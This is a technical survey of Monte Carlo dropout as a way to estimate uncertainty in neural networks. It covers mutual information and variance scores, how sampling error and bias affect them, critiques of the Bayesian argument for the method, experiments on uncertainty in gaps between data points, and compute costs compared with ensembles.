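Mutual information separates disagreement from noise most directly, because it splits the total uncertainty into a part for each. But it may not pick the best examples to label, and some of the disagreement may not be epistemic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the score as an imperfect estimator of the information to be gained.

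The average p̄ must come from the same passes as the individual entropies. If the user substitutes the prediction made with dropout off, the score no longer equals the average KL divergence and can be negative. Even with the right average, rounding can produce tiny negative values when the members nearly agree, and the user can set these to zero.

For outputs with many parts, the user can calculate the score for each part and average the results. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) does this with language models, calculating mutual information for every token (a word or piece of a word) and averaging over the text.

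### Spread near 0 and 1

The standard deviation of a class probability across passes is a simpler measure of disagreement. *Calibrated and uncertain?* uses it for two-class problems. With more classes, the user can average it over all of them, which Gal and colleagues describe as more ad hoc than the other scores. It also distinguishes input A, where it is zero, from input B, where it is 0.45. Its weakness is that probabilities have limited room to vary near 0 and 1. If a class has an average probability of 0.01, its variance can't exceed 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, however strongly the members disagree.

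Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, show how variance is related to mutual information. If the members' predictions are close together,

I ≈ ½ Σ꜀ Var[p(c)]/p̄(c),

where Var[p(c)] is the variance across members of the probability of class c. Dividing by the average probability gives more weight to variation in rare classes. For members split evenly between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), each class has variance 0.01. The formula gives ½(0.01/0.5 + 0.01/0.5) = 0.020, which matches the exact value to three decimals. For input B it gives 0.405 instead of 0.495, because the predictions are too far apart. Toure and Stephens propose a warning based on how lopsided the probabilities are around their average, but on input B they are perfectly symmetric, so this check would miss the error.

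The approximation also assigns a share of the disagreement to each class. An overall score of 0.3 nats could reflect confusion between two harmless conditions or between a harmless and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens tested the class shares on photographs of the retina, using 30 passes of a Bayesian network without dropout. The system referred the highest-scoring cases and kept the rest. Over a range of referral rates, the researchers measured how often it labelled a serious case as safe among those it kept. Scoring by the serious classes' shares reduced this risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. The advantage depends on knowing in advance which classes are dangerous.

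Mutual information also has a weakness. It stays low when members give different classes the higher probability, but only by a small margin. If half the members assign cat and dog probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and the other half assign (0.4, 0.6), the score is only 0.020, about 4% of the score for input B. Gillis and Trappenberg report the criticism that mutual information underestimates epistemic uncertainty in such cases. Whether 0.020 is too low depends on the purpose. A low score makes sense for choosing which inputs to label, because both groups assign the classes nearly equal probabilities, so a label would provide little evidence about which group is right.

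An alternative score averages the KL divergence over all pairs of members instead of measuring each member's distance from the mean. On input B, the divergence between two members on opposite sides is 0.9 ln 19 = 2.65 nats. Of the 16 ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, half are on opposite sides, so the score is about 1.32 nats.

This pairwise score is more sensitive but less stable, because it has no upper limit. If the members on input B gave their top class a probability of 0.999999 instead of 0.95, mutual information would rise from 0.495 to almost 0.693, its maximum. The pairwise score would rise to about 6.9, so a few overconfident members could dominate the ranking of a pool. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that replacing KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each pair restores an upper limit but makes the score somewhat less sensitive. Both pairwise scores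 also need more arithmetic, since 100 members form 10,000 ordered pairs.

### Variance for numerical predictions

When the network predicts a number, such as a temperature, there are no classes to vote for. The basic score is the variance of the members' predictions:

(1/T) Σₜ (ŷₜ − ȳ)²,

where ŷₜ is member t's prediction and ȳ is the average. It responds only to disagreement. To obtain the full uncertainty of a new measurement, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant 1/τ for the noise in the data, where

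τ = (1 − p)l²/(2Nλ).

Here N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and l expresses how smooth the user expects the function to be. In the experiments, they searched for the τ that best fitted held-out data. Adding 1/τ widens every error bar but doesn't change the ranking of inputs, since 1/τ is the same for all of them.

Noise often varies between inputs, and a network can learn to predict it. Each member then outputs a mean μₜ and a noise variance sₜ², and the total variance has two parts, which Gillis and Trappenberg write as

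(1/T) Σₜ sₜ² + (1/T) Σₜ (μₜ − μ̄)².

The first part is the average predicted noise and the second is the disagreement between the means. Suppose four members predict temperatures of 18, 22, 18 and 22 degrees, each with a noise variance of 9. The noise part is 9, the disagreement is 4, and the total is 13. Ranking inputs by the total would favour noisy ones, as ranking by predictive entropy does in classification.

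*Bayesian Active Learning By Distribution Disagreement* (2025) adapts BALD to regression by comparing the uncertainty of the average prediction with that of each member's prediction. It suggests measuring uncertainty by either the standard deviation or the entropy of the predicted distribution.

### How many passes a score needs

All these scores depend on which masks the user happens to draw. A second committee drawn from the same network would give somewhat different numbers. If the outputs across masks are roughly normally distributed, the typical error of a variance estimate, as a fraction of the true variance, is

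√(2/(T − 1)).

The relative error of the variance is 47% with 10 passes, 20% with 50 and 14% with 100. Halving the error takes about four times as many passes. The relative error of the standard deviation is roughly half as large, or about 24%, 10% and 7%.

Ten passes, which Gal and Ghahramani considered enough for a reasonable estimate, can therefore reveal a large difference in uncertainty but not a small one. If one input's true variance is 20% higher than another's and each input gets its own masks, ten passes rank them correctly only about 60% of the time, and 100 passes a little over 80%. Sharing masks across the batch helps when the two inputs respond similarly to the same masks, because the errors in their estimated variances then partly cancel.

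The formula is too optimistic when most members agree and a few give very different answers. The estimate then depends mainly on how many of these outliers happen to be drawn. A simple check is to draw two separate committees from the same network, score the same pool with both, and compare the rankings.

Sampling error can change which examples a user selects. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning (2021)* reports that repeated runs chose very different sets of points because the mutual information was a random estimate. With MC dropout, the estimates fell within a fairly narrow range. When the true scores are close, even a small sampling error can reorder them.

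Mutual information is also too low on average when the committee has few members, because it measures disagreement from the committee's own average. The members' predictions are always closer to that average than to the average over all possible masks. With a single pass, the average is that pass's own prediction, so the score is always zero.

The approximation by Toure and Stephens gives the size of the bias. The variance of T values around their own average is, on average, a fraction 1/T lower than the true variance, so mutual information is also about 1/T too low. Input B provides a check. Suppose that half of all possible masks give (0.95, 0.05) and the other half give (0.05, 0.95), so the true score is 0.495. A random committee of four can split in three ways:

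| Split among four members | Probability | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3–1 | 0.5 | 0.390 |
| 2–2 | 0.375 | 0.495 |

The average is 0.5 × 0.390 + 0.375 × 0.495 = 0.380. This is 23% below the true score, close to the 25% that the rule predicts. The average member entropy has no such bias, so the whole shortfall comes from the predictive entropy.

With ten passes the shortfall is about 10%, and with 100 it is about 1%, much less than the random error in a single input's score. If every input gets the same number of passes, the bias lowers all the scores by a similar proportion and barely changes their order. It matters more with a fixed threshold. If the user sets one with 100 passes and then runs the system with five to save time, scores will be about 20% lower on average, and some inputs that should go to a person will fall below the threshold. Multiplying the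 score by T/(T − 1) removes most of the bias. In the four-member example this raises the average from 0.380 to 0.507, slightly above the true 0.495, but the three possible splits still give very different scores.

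## Deciding what the disagreement means

People use a disagreement score to learn how much the training data leaves the answer undetermined, but the score only measures how much the answer changes from one dropout mask to another. Gal and Ghahramani made MC dropout popular with a Bayesian argument for treating this variation as a measure of that uncertainty. Later work found weaknesses in the argument's mathematics and in how the variation behaves on simple problems.

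### The Bayesian argument for MC dropout

A Bayesian treatment of a network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The data turn the prior into a posterior by raising the probability of weights that fit well and lowering the rest. The model's prediction is the average of the predictions from all possible settings of the weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability, and the spread of those predictions is the model's uncertainty. Nobody can compute this average exactly except for the smallest networks.

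Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q that is easy to sample. The user chooses a family of such distributions and searches it for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. The posterior itself is unknown, but the same member also minimises a quantity that doesn't contain it:

−Σₙ ∫ q(ω) ln P(yₙ | xₙ, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ P(ω)).

Here ω is the set of all weights, P(ω) is the prior, and the sum runs over the N training examples. The first term is small when weights drawn from q predict the training answers well. The second term is small when q is close to the prior, so minimizing it keeps q from concentrating on the single best-fitting set of weights.

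Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that dropout already samples from. Switching off a unit sets all the weights leaving it to zero, so each mask turns a layer's weight table M into a random table with some columns set to zero. The distribution of these random tables is q, and only the numbers in M need to be fitted.

The first term then becomes the usual dropout loss. Averaging over every mask is impossible, but one random mask per training example gives an estimate that is correct on average. If the noise in the answers is normal with variance 1/τ, then −ln P(yₙ | xₙ, ω) equals τ/2 times the squared error, plus a constant. The second term becomes weight decay, the common penalty on large weights. For a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1/l, it comes to roughly (1 − p)l²/2 times the sum of the squared weights, written ‖M‖². Adding the two terms and dividing by τN gives

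(1/N) Σₙ ½(yₙ − ŷₙ)² + [(1 − p)l²/(2τN)] ‖M‖².

This is what people already minimise when they train with dropout and weight decay of strength λ, provided that

λ = (1 − p)l²/(2τN).

This rearranges the earlier formula for τ. By this argument, training a network with dropout and weight decay is variational inference, even if the person training it doesn't know that.

The identity implies that weight decay should shrink as the dataset grows, if the other quantities stay fixed. With p = 0.2, l = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 (so τ = 4) and 1,000 examples, the matching weight decay is 0.8/8,000 = 0.0001. With 10,000 examples it should fall to 0.00001. A user who leaves it at 0.0001 is implicitly assuming that τ has dropped to 0.4, which means a noise standard deviation of about 1.6. Collecting more examples doesn't make each one noisier, so either the weight decay or the assumed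 prior has to change.

Substituting q for the posterior justifies the mean and variance that MC dropout calculates from the stochastic passes. Gal and Ghahramani warn that these two numbers describe only a small part of the full predictive distribution, which they expect to have many separate peaks.

The derivation uses a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of several Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal, and a covariance function determines how closely the values at two inputs vary together. In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani define a covariance function as an average over infinitely many random hidden units, then approximate it with K units, which produces an ordinary network layer. The type of unit therefore affects the model's uncertainty far from the data.

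They illustrated this with about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. None of their models reproduced the measurements' regular cycle when extrapolating. Far beyond the training data, the full network with dropout off predicted a senseless value and gave no indication of uncertainty. A committee drawn from the same ReLU network also predicted badly, but its spread had grown wide, as had that of a standard Gaussian process. But the spread from a network of tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, stayed bounded, and the researchers had to magnify it to make it visible in the plot.

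Their larger test compared MC dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets of 308 to 515,345 examples. Besides accuracy, they measured predictive log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density a method assigns to the true answers, which penalises error bars that are too narrow or too wide. Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets, and the researchers reported that it also had the lowest error on all but one. On Boston house prices, dropout's log-likelihood was −2.46, compared with −2.57 and −2.90 for the other methods.

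These results support the Bayesian reading less strongly than they appear to. The test examples came from random splits of each dataset, so they resembled the training examples. The error bars also included the constant 1/τ, which the researchers had tuned on held-out data. A method can do well on such a test if its error bars have the right average width, even if they don't widen where data are missing. With a dropout rate of zero, which makes all the passes identical, the Boston log-likelihood was still −2.59, nearly equal to that of the better of the two Bayesian methods.

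### Whether the spread shrinks with more data

A posterior narrows as data accumulate. For an average estimated from n measurements, the posterior's standard deviation falls roughly as 1/√n. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of a dropout committee need not fall at all. Training minimises the average loss over the examples plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every example ten times leaves that average unchanged, so the same weights minimise it. The dropout rate is also unchanged, so the committee is identical. Exact Bayesian inference would treat the copies as new observations, and having ten times as many would cut the posterior's standard deviation by about two-thirds.

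Although Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", its reasoning also applies approximately to fresh examples, which can contain new information where duplicates can't. Once a dataset is large, adding more data from the same source barely changes the average loss at each setting of the weights, so it barely changes the committee either.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread for a network small enough to solve by hand. It has K units and no input, and its output is the sum of the units that remain on. Each unit contributes the same weight w, so with dropout rate p the output has mean Kw(1 − p) and variance Kw²p(1 − p). Training minimises the expected squared distance from the average target ȳ, which is the variance plus the square of the gap between the mean and ȳ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

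w = ȳ/(K(1 − p) + p),

and therefore

variance = Kp(1 − p)ȳ²/(K(1 − p) + p)².

With 500 units, a dropout rate of 0.2 and a target of 10, the denominator in the first formula is 400.2, so w is about 0.025. The variance is 500 × 0.16 × 100/400.2², or about 0.050. The formula doesn't include the number of examples or the noise in them.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked this by training such networks on 3,200 random numbers with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of either 1 or 10. The last column below adds the noise variance divided by 3,200, which is the variance a Bayesian would calculate for the average given known noise and a very broad prior.

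| Dropout rate | Noise (standard deviation) | Variance from the formula | Measured variance | Bayesian variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

A hundredfold rise in the noise variance raised the measured spread by less than a third at either dropout rate. Even that small increase in spread probably doesn't reflect uncertainty about the average. A million passes leave almost no sampling error, so a more likely cause is that noisy training left the weights slightly unequal, which increases the variance. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives about 160 times the Bayesian variance for the low-noise data and 1.6 times for the noisy data.

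The variance also grows with the square of the target, so the standard deviation in this example is always about 2.2% of the prediction. That is 0.22 degrees for a temperature of 10 degrees Celsius, but 6.3 degrees if the same temperature is recorded as 283 kelvin. Verdoja and Kyrki saw a similar effect in a larger non-linear network, where the spread grew with the size of the output. When they added an output bias, a constant that dropout doesn't affect, and trained the network on noisy data around a constant value, the bias came to supply the whole prediction and the spread vanished.

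In regression, ranking inputs by variance can put an input at the top because its predicted value is large. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken this effect.

Verdoja and Kyrki's formula assumes a linear network with equal weights, no bias and no weight decay. The lemma assumes that the dropout rate is fixed and that the weight penalty is fixed relative to the average loss. Foong, Burt and colleagues point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) that the fixed penalty conflicts with Gal and Ghahramani's theory, in which the identity for λ requires weight decay to fall as the dataset grows. Duplicating the data will therefore change the committee for a user who follows the identity.

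The reply is a valid objection to the lemma as stated, but it doesn't show that the spread shrinks. Osband and colleagues solved a one-layer network with weight decay and found that the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is the same at every strength of decay. Reducing the decay therefore moves the mean closer to the target without shrinking the spread relative to the mean.

Changing the dropout rate has a larger effect. In the one-layer example, a rate of about 0.0016 would reproduce the Bayesian variance for the quiet data, and about 0.135 would for the noisy data. No fixed default suits both, but *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) shows that a network can learn its rate during training. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but note that it doesn't guarantee how close the result will be to exact Bayesian inference.

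Osband and colleagues also trained a non-linear network with two hidden layers of 20 units on growing amounts of data. The dropout spread did not settle, while an ensemble of networks trained on resampled data behaved much more sensibly. They also describe a system that must choose repeatedly between two options, one slightly better than the other. Each time, it draws a random mask and takes whichever option then looks best. Some masks switch off every unit that favours the better option, so however much evidence accumulates, the system keeps choosing the worse one at some minimum rate, and its losses grow in proportion to the number of choices.

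Like other errors of scale, this one affects rules with a fixed threshold more than it affects the ranking of a pool. If the rule is to stop collecting labels when the average disagreement falls below 0.1, the disagreement may never fall that far, or may fall for reasons unrelated to the amount of data.

### Whether the members are samples from a posterior

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the distribution q itself. A posterior over continuous weights normally covers a whole region, while q consists of isolated points. If a model has two weights, training sets them to (3, 2), and dropout acts on each separately, the only possible members are (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Whatever the data, the members form a rectangle with one corner at zero, and the opposite corner determines the other two. Le Folgoc and colleagues call the separate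 peaks a "design artefact" because they appear even when the true posterior has a single peak.

They demonstrated the problem on a model with ten weights, using noisy data generated by a function that the model could represent exactly. Switching each weight on or off gives 1,024 possible members, and none of them matched the true function. The dropout distribution therefore assigned that function zero probability, and its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. Several approximations based on normal distributions had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2 nats.

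The zero probability is not a strong objection by itself, because it applies to every finite ensemble. Five separately trained networks are five points in weight space and will almost never include the true function. Even a thousand draws from the exact posterior would fail this test, although they would describe the posterior well. Le Folgoc and colleagues acknowledge that a single trained network also fails it.

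Dropout differs from exact posterior sampling and deep ensembles in where its points lie. Draws from the exact posterior concentrate where the posterior is high, and more draws fill that region more finely. Each network in a deep ensemble reaches its position through its own training. Drawing more members of a dropout committee only samples the same fixed arrangement of points more thoroughly.

The data still influence the disagreement, so "artefact" is too strong a word if it suggests otherwise. Training with dropout lowers the average loss over many masks, so it finds shared weights with which most members fit reasonably well, but it doesn't adjust how much each member counts. Le Folgoc and colleagues offer a second interpretation, in which dropout changes the model by attaching a random on-off switch to each weight. A full Bayesian treatment would use the data to learn which combinations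 of switches are plausible, but MC dropout keeps drawing them from the prior. A mask that ruins the network's fit to its training data is therefore as likely to be drawn as any other mask with the same number of units off, and its prediction counts just as much.

The isolated points also cause trouble in the derivation. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, showed that the KL term in the variational objective is undefined for ordinary dropout. Ghahramani also co-wrote the original argument. The KL divergence from q to the prior is defined only if q gives zero probability to everything that has zero probability under the prior. Dropout fails this condition because it puts all of q's probability on exact points, each of which has zero probability under a normal prior.

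Gal and Ghahramani had avoided this by blurring every point into a very narrow normal distribution. For one weight with a standard normal prior, blurring a point at m to a width of σ gives

KL = ln(1/σ) + (m² + σ² − 1)/2.

As σ shrinks from 0.01 to 0.000001, the first part grows from 4.6 to 13.8, and it has no upper limit. But it doesn't contain m, so it doesn't affect where training puts the weight. The part that contains m is m²/2, which is weight decay.

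Hron and colleagues proved that this repair works in general. After subtracting a constant that grows without limit, the divergence converges to a definite quantity, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. A different repair, which rounds the prior and q to an ever finer grid, gives the same quantity. Minimising it requires the same weight updates that Gal and Ghahramani used, so the training procedure does not need to change.

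The repair loses one guarantee. In standard variational inference, the objective is a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the whole dataset, so users can choose the prior's settings by optimising it. The quasi-KL version has a different bound, which depends partly on how well the prior suits the restricted family of distributions, so optimising the prior against it can favour settings that suit dropout. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why practitioners usually have to find those settings by searching on validation data.

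"Variational Bayesian dropout: pitfalls and fixes" leaves open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a good approximation to the posterior. Minimising it gives a reasonable result in one case that the paper solves. When a normal distribution in many dimensions is approximated by one confined to fewer dimensions, the best approximation keeps the directions with the most variance, as principal component analysis does.

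### Whether the spread rises in a gap between data

Most users care more about whether disagreement increases where the model has no data than about the mathematical status of q. If a chemist has measured a reaction only below 10 degrees and above 30 degrees, a useful measure of uncertainty should be larger at 20 degrees than at either edge of the gap. Foong and colleagues proved that a dropout committee's disagreement can't follow this pattern if the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout isn't applied to the inputs.

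The proof is short. Write the network's output for an input x as

f(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ max(0, aᵢ(x)), with aᵢ(x) = uᵢ·x + vᵢ.

Here b, wᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ are trained numbers that stay fixed, and only the mask values zᵢ are random. Each zᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise, so its variance is p/(1 − p). Because the mask values are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances:

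Var f(x) = [p/(1 − p)] Σᵢ wᵢ² max(0, aᵢ(x))².

In each term of the sum, max(0, a)² is zero for negative a and then rises as a². Its slope never decreases, so it is convex, meaning that the curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Along any straight path through the input space, aᵢ(x) changes at a constant rate, so the term is convex along that path too. A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is also convex, so the variance is convex in x.

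So the variance at any point between two inputs is at most the larger of the variances at those inputs. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both edges of the chemist's gap, it can't exceed 0.1 anywhere inside, but it can be lower. For example, a network with two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), each with an output weight of 1, has a variance of 0.25x² at a dropout rate of 0.2. If the data are at −1 and 1, the variance is 0.25 at the data and zero halfway between them.

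The proof holds for any values of the weights, so more training, a different prior, extra units or a different dropout rate can't remove the limit. Dropping inputs as well loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. The variance is then no longer convex, but at the origin it still can't exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround the origin. Users usually centre their data on zero, so the origin often lies between data points. Gal and Ghahramani's main results on the ten regression datasets came from networks with a single hidden layer, so one of these two limits applied to those networks.

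Convexity does allow the spread to rise beyond the outermost data. Error bars that widen in extrapolation, as they did in the carbon dioxide test, are therefore not evidence that a committee's spread will also rise in a gap between data points.

A limit on dropout would be harmless if exact Bayesian inference had it too, as it does in linear regression. To check, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points. They compared the dropout spread with two references for the exact posterior: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and the Gaussian process that a Bayesian network becomes when its hidden layer is infinitely wide. The two references gave almost the same result, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The dropout committee's spread was no larger between the clusters than at them, so in this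 case the missing uncertainty came from the approximation rather than the model.

### More layers remove the limit only in principle

Foong and colleagues proved that a second hidden layer makes it possible for a dropout network to approximate any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance simultaneously, as closely as desired, on a bounded region of inputs. The theorem holds for every dropout rate between 0 and 1, provided that dropout is not applied to the inputs.

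The construction shows how a network could confine its disagreement to a gap. One group of second-layer units produces the mean prediction, with the work spread over so many units that losing some of them hardly matters. Two further units both compute the same positive function s(x), and their output weights are +1 and −1. When both are on or both are off, they cancel. When only one is on, the output moves up or down by s(x). Without the usual rescaling of surviving units, the pair adds nothing to the mean and adds a variance of

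2p(1 − p)s(x)².

If s(x) is large inside the gap and close to zero elsewhere, the members disagree only inside the gap. At a dropout rate of 0.2, s(x) must be about 1.77 in the gap to give a standard deviation of 1 there.

When dropout is applied to the inputs, a committee can't be nearly certain of very different values at two points, however many layers the network has. Suppose the network has a single input, which dropout removes with probability p. Without that input, a member's output is the same for every x, so if p = 0.2, about a fifth of the members each give the same answer at both points. Foong and colleagues show that if the standard deviation is below ε at two points, the mean predictions there differ by at most 2ε√(2/p), which is about 0.63 for p = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The restriction weakens quickly with more inputs, because dropout rarely removes all of them at once.

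Training may not find a suitable network even when one exists. Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers on the two-cluster data and compared the dropout standard deviation with that of the matching Gaussian process at 300 points along a line through both clusters. The dropout standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Adding layers did not help. A prior that allowed less variation made the committees less overconfident in the gap but even more underconfident at the data. Clusters in five dimensions gave similar results.

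They had set the weight decay according to Gal and Ghahramani's theory, so the failure doesn't come from neglecting that condition.

In a further experiment, the researchers first trained a network with two hidden layers to copy the mean and variance of the reference directly, which produced the right uncertainty in the gap. They then shifted gradually to the standard dropout objective and trained on that alone for another 100,000 steps. The extra uncertainty in the gap disappeared. Since training moved away from a good solution, the objective must be at least partly responsible for the loss, and a better search for its minimum would not be enough.

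These tests all used narrow networks on problems with few input variables, where Foong and colleagues consider the result most relevant. In an image dataset with thousands of pixels, a new picture seldom lies between two training pictures in any simple sense. The theorem does not directly apply to such cases, so benchmarks with changed or unfamiliar images are a better guide.

### The gap experiments of 2025

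Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated the test with a network set up much as an ordinary user might. The target was a wave added to a random parabola. The training inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and also on 50 points with 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, both with a dropout rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

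More data made all three methods more accurate. The 95% bands of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were narrow near the data and widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the range. The dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere. It became wider with noisier data, so the one-layer result that noise has no effect doesn't fully hold for this network. But the band widened by a similar amount in all regions, so it still wasn't noticeably wider in the gap.

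A test with two inputs gave the same result. The target function had ripples inside a circle, and the researchers trained both models only on points outside it. They used 500 points for the Gaussian process and 10,000 for a wider dropout network so that both fitted the area outside the circle about equally well. Inside the circle, the dropout network made large errors, but its variance was the same as outside. The Gaussian process was clearly less certain there.

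The comparison is less controlled than the one by Foong and colleagues. The Bayesian network used tanh units, the dropout network used ReLU units, and the Gaussian process had a smooth covariance function that corresponds to neither, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than dropout. The researchers also kept the weight decay at 0.0001 for every size of dataset, although in theory it should fall as data are added. They say more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method entirely. However, Foong and colleagues also found a flat band when they used matched models and the theoretically correct weight decay.

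Djupskås and colleagues then trained the same dropout network several times, starting from different random weights. Each run produced a flat band, but their average curves differed, most of all where there were no data. When the researchers pooled the predictions from all the runs, the combined band widened in the gap and at the ends, much like those of the two Bayesian methods. The resemblance was even closer when they trained the networks without dropout. In this experiment, the useful signal about missing data came mostly from differences between separately trained networks, with little from the dropout masks, so obtaining it requires several training runs.

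## Counting the cost against several trained networks

A dropout committee needs one training run, while an ensemble needs several. But the committee usually has more members, and every member has to process every input. Which method takes less compute therefore depends on how many inputs the user scores after each training run.

A forward pass, one run of one input through the network, is a convenient unit of computation. A training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes per example because, by Graham and colleagues' count, running the forward pass, calculating how each weight should change, and passing errors back to earlier layers all take the same number of multiplications. Training one network on N examples for E epochs (complete runs through the training data) therefore takes about as much computation as 3NE forward passes.

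| | M separate networks | Dropout committee with T passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3NEM passes | 3NE passes |
| Stored weights | M sets | 1 set |
| Scoring one input | M passes | T passes |

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the same comparison. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, the ensemble needed five training runs, five stored networks and five passes per case. The dropout committee needed one training run, one stored network and 20 passes per case. The user can also change the committee's number of passes after training, whereas enlarging the ensemble requires more training.

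### When the training saving runs out

Suppose a user has 50,000 training examples and trains for 100 epochs. One network costs 3 × 50,000 × 100 = 15 million passes and five cost 75 million, so a dropout committee saves 60 million. If the committee makes 50 passes per input, each scored input costs 45 passes more than with five networks. The saving is gone after

60,000,000 / 45 ≈ 1.3 million inputs.

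A system that scores one image per second gets there in about 15 days. In general, the break-even number of inputs is

3NE(M − 1)/(T − M).

The break-even point falls to about 630,000 inputs with 100 passes and rises to 12 million with ten. With five passes or fewer, the committee never requires more computation than the separately trained networks.

The formula assumes that both kinds of network train for the same number of epochs, but Graham and colleagues note that dropout networks tend to need more. If the dropout network needs 200 epochs instead of 100, it saves only 45 million passes, and the break-even point drops to a million inputs.

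Small training sets also lower the break-even point. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained networks on 85 simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam for 200 epochs. The ensemble had ten networks, and the dropout committee made 50 passes. By the formula, the committee saves 459,000 passes in training and needs 40 more for each new design, so it needs less computation overall for up to about 11,000 designs. Chavare reports 2.6 hours of training for the dropout network and about ten hours for the ensemble, but the ensemble ran on a much faster graphics processor (GPU), so the ratio of the two times understates the difference in computation.

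### Times measured in 2026

*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) provides the best recent check on these formulas. It timed several methods on the same Nvidia H100 GPU, using networks that classified CIFAR-10 images. The dropout committee used five passes, and the ensemble had five networks.

| | One ordinary network | Dropout committee | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
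| One epoch, 50,000 images | 40.05 s | 40.97 s | 194.52 s |
| Scoring 10,000 images | 2.83 s | 13.66 s | 13.27 s |

The paper's text gives 164.52 seconds for one epoch of training the ensemble. This report uses the figure in the paper's table instead, which is closer to five times the single network's time.

These times agree well with the rule of three passes per training step. The dropout network took 0.82 milliseconds per image in training and 0.27 per pass in scoring, a ratio of 3.0. Over 100 epochs, it takes about 15,400 seconds less to train than the ensemble. If scoring time grows in proportion to the number of passes, a committee of 50 needs about 123 seconds more than the ensemble to score every 10,000 images. The total times are then equal at about 1.2 million images, close to the 1.3 million estimated by counting passes.

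On four image-segmentation datasets in the same paper, the ensemble took 3.2 to 5.6 times as long per epoch as the dropout network. Scoring times were again similar for the two methods, because both used the same number of passes.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) timed whole training runs on an older GPU. A run took 15 minutes for a single network, 18 for the dropout network, and 75 for an ensemble of four networks. The three extra minutes for dropout were probably spent on evaluation, since the times include it and the researchers turned dropout on only for testing. The single network had 11.17 million weights (about 45 megabytes at four bytes per weight), and the ensemble had 44.71 million (about 179 megabytes).

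They also timed BatchEnsemble, in which the members share one large set of weights and each has a small set of multipliers. It needed only 11.22 million weights but took 61 minutes to train, because each member had to process every example. Sharing weights reduces storage, but it shortens training only if the members don't each need their own pass through the data.

### Skipping the units that are off

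A stochastic pass normally takes as much computation as an ordinary one, because the computer calculates the switched-off units and then multiplies them by zero. Much of this work can be skipped, because a weight between two layers matters only if the units at both ends are on. With dropout rates p and q in the two layers, only a fraction (1 − p)(1 − q) of the multiplications is needed. If both rates are 0.5, the computer can skip 75% of them.

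Graham and colleagues skip the dropped units by multiplying the whole batch by a submatrix that contains only the weights between units that are on. This requires every input in the batch to have the same mask. With independent dropout, each input needs a different submatrix, and checking whether a multiplication is necessary takes longer than doing it. *DNN Training Acceleration via Exploring GPGPU Friendly Sparsity* (2022) explains that the problem is worse on a GPU because groups of threads run in step, so a thread that skips a unit has to wait for the rest of its group to finish theirs.

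In one test, on a three-layer network with 500 units per hidden layer and batches of 100, the submatrix method cut training time by 33% compared with the same network without dropout. It cut training time by 42% compared with independent dropout, which takes extra time to draw and apply a separate mask for each input. These figures imply that independent dropout was about 16% slower than training without dropout.

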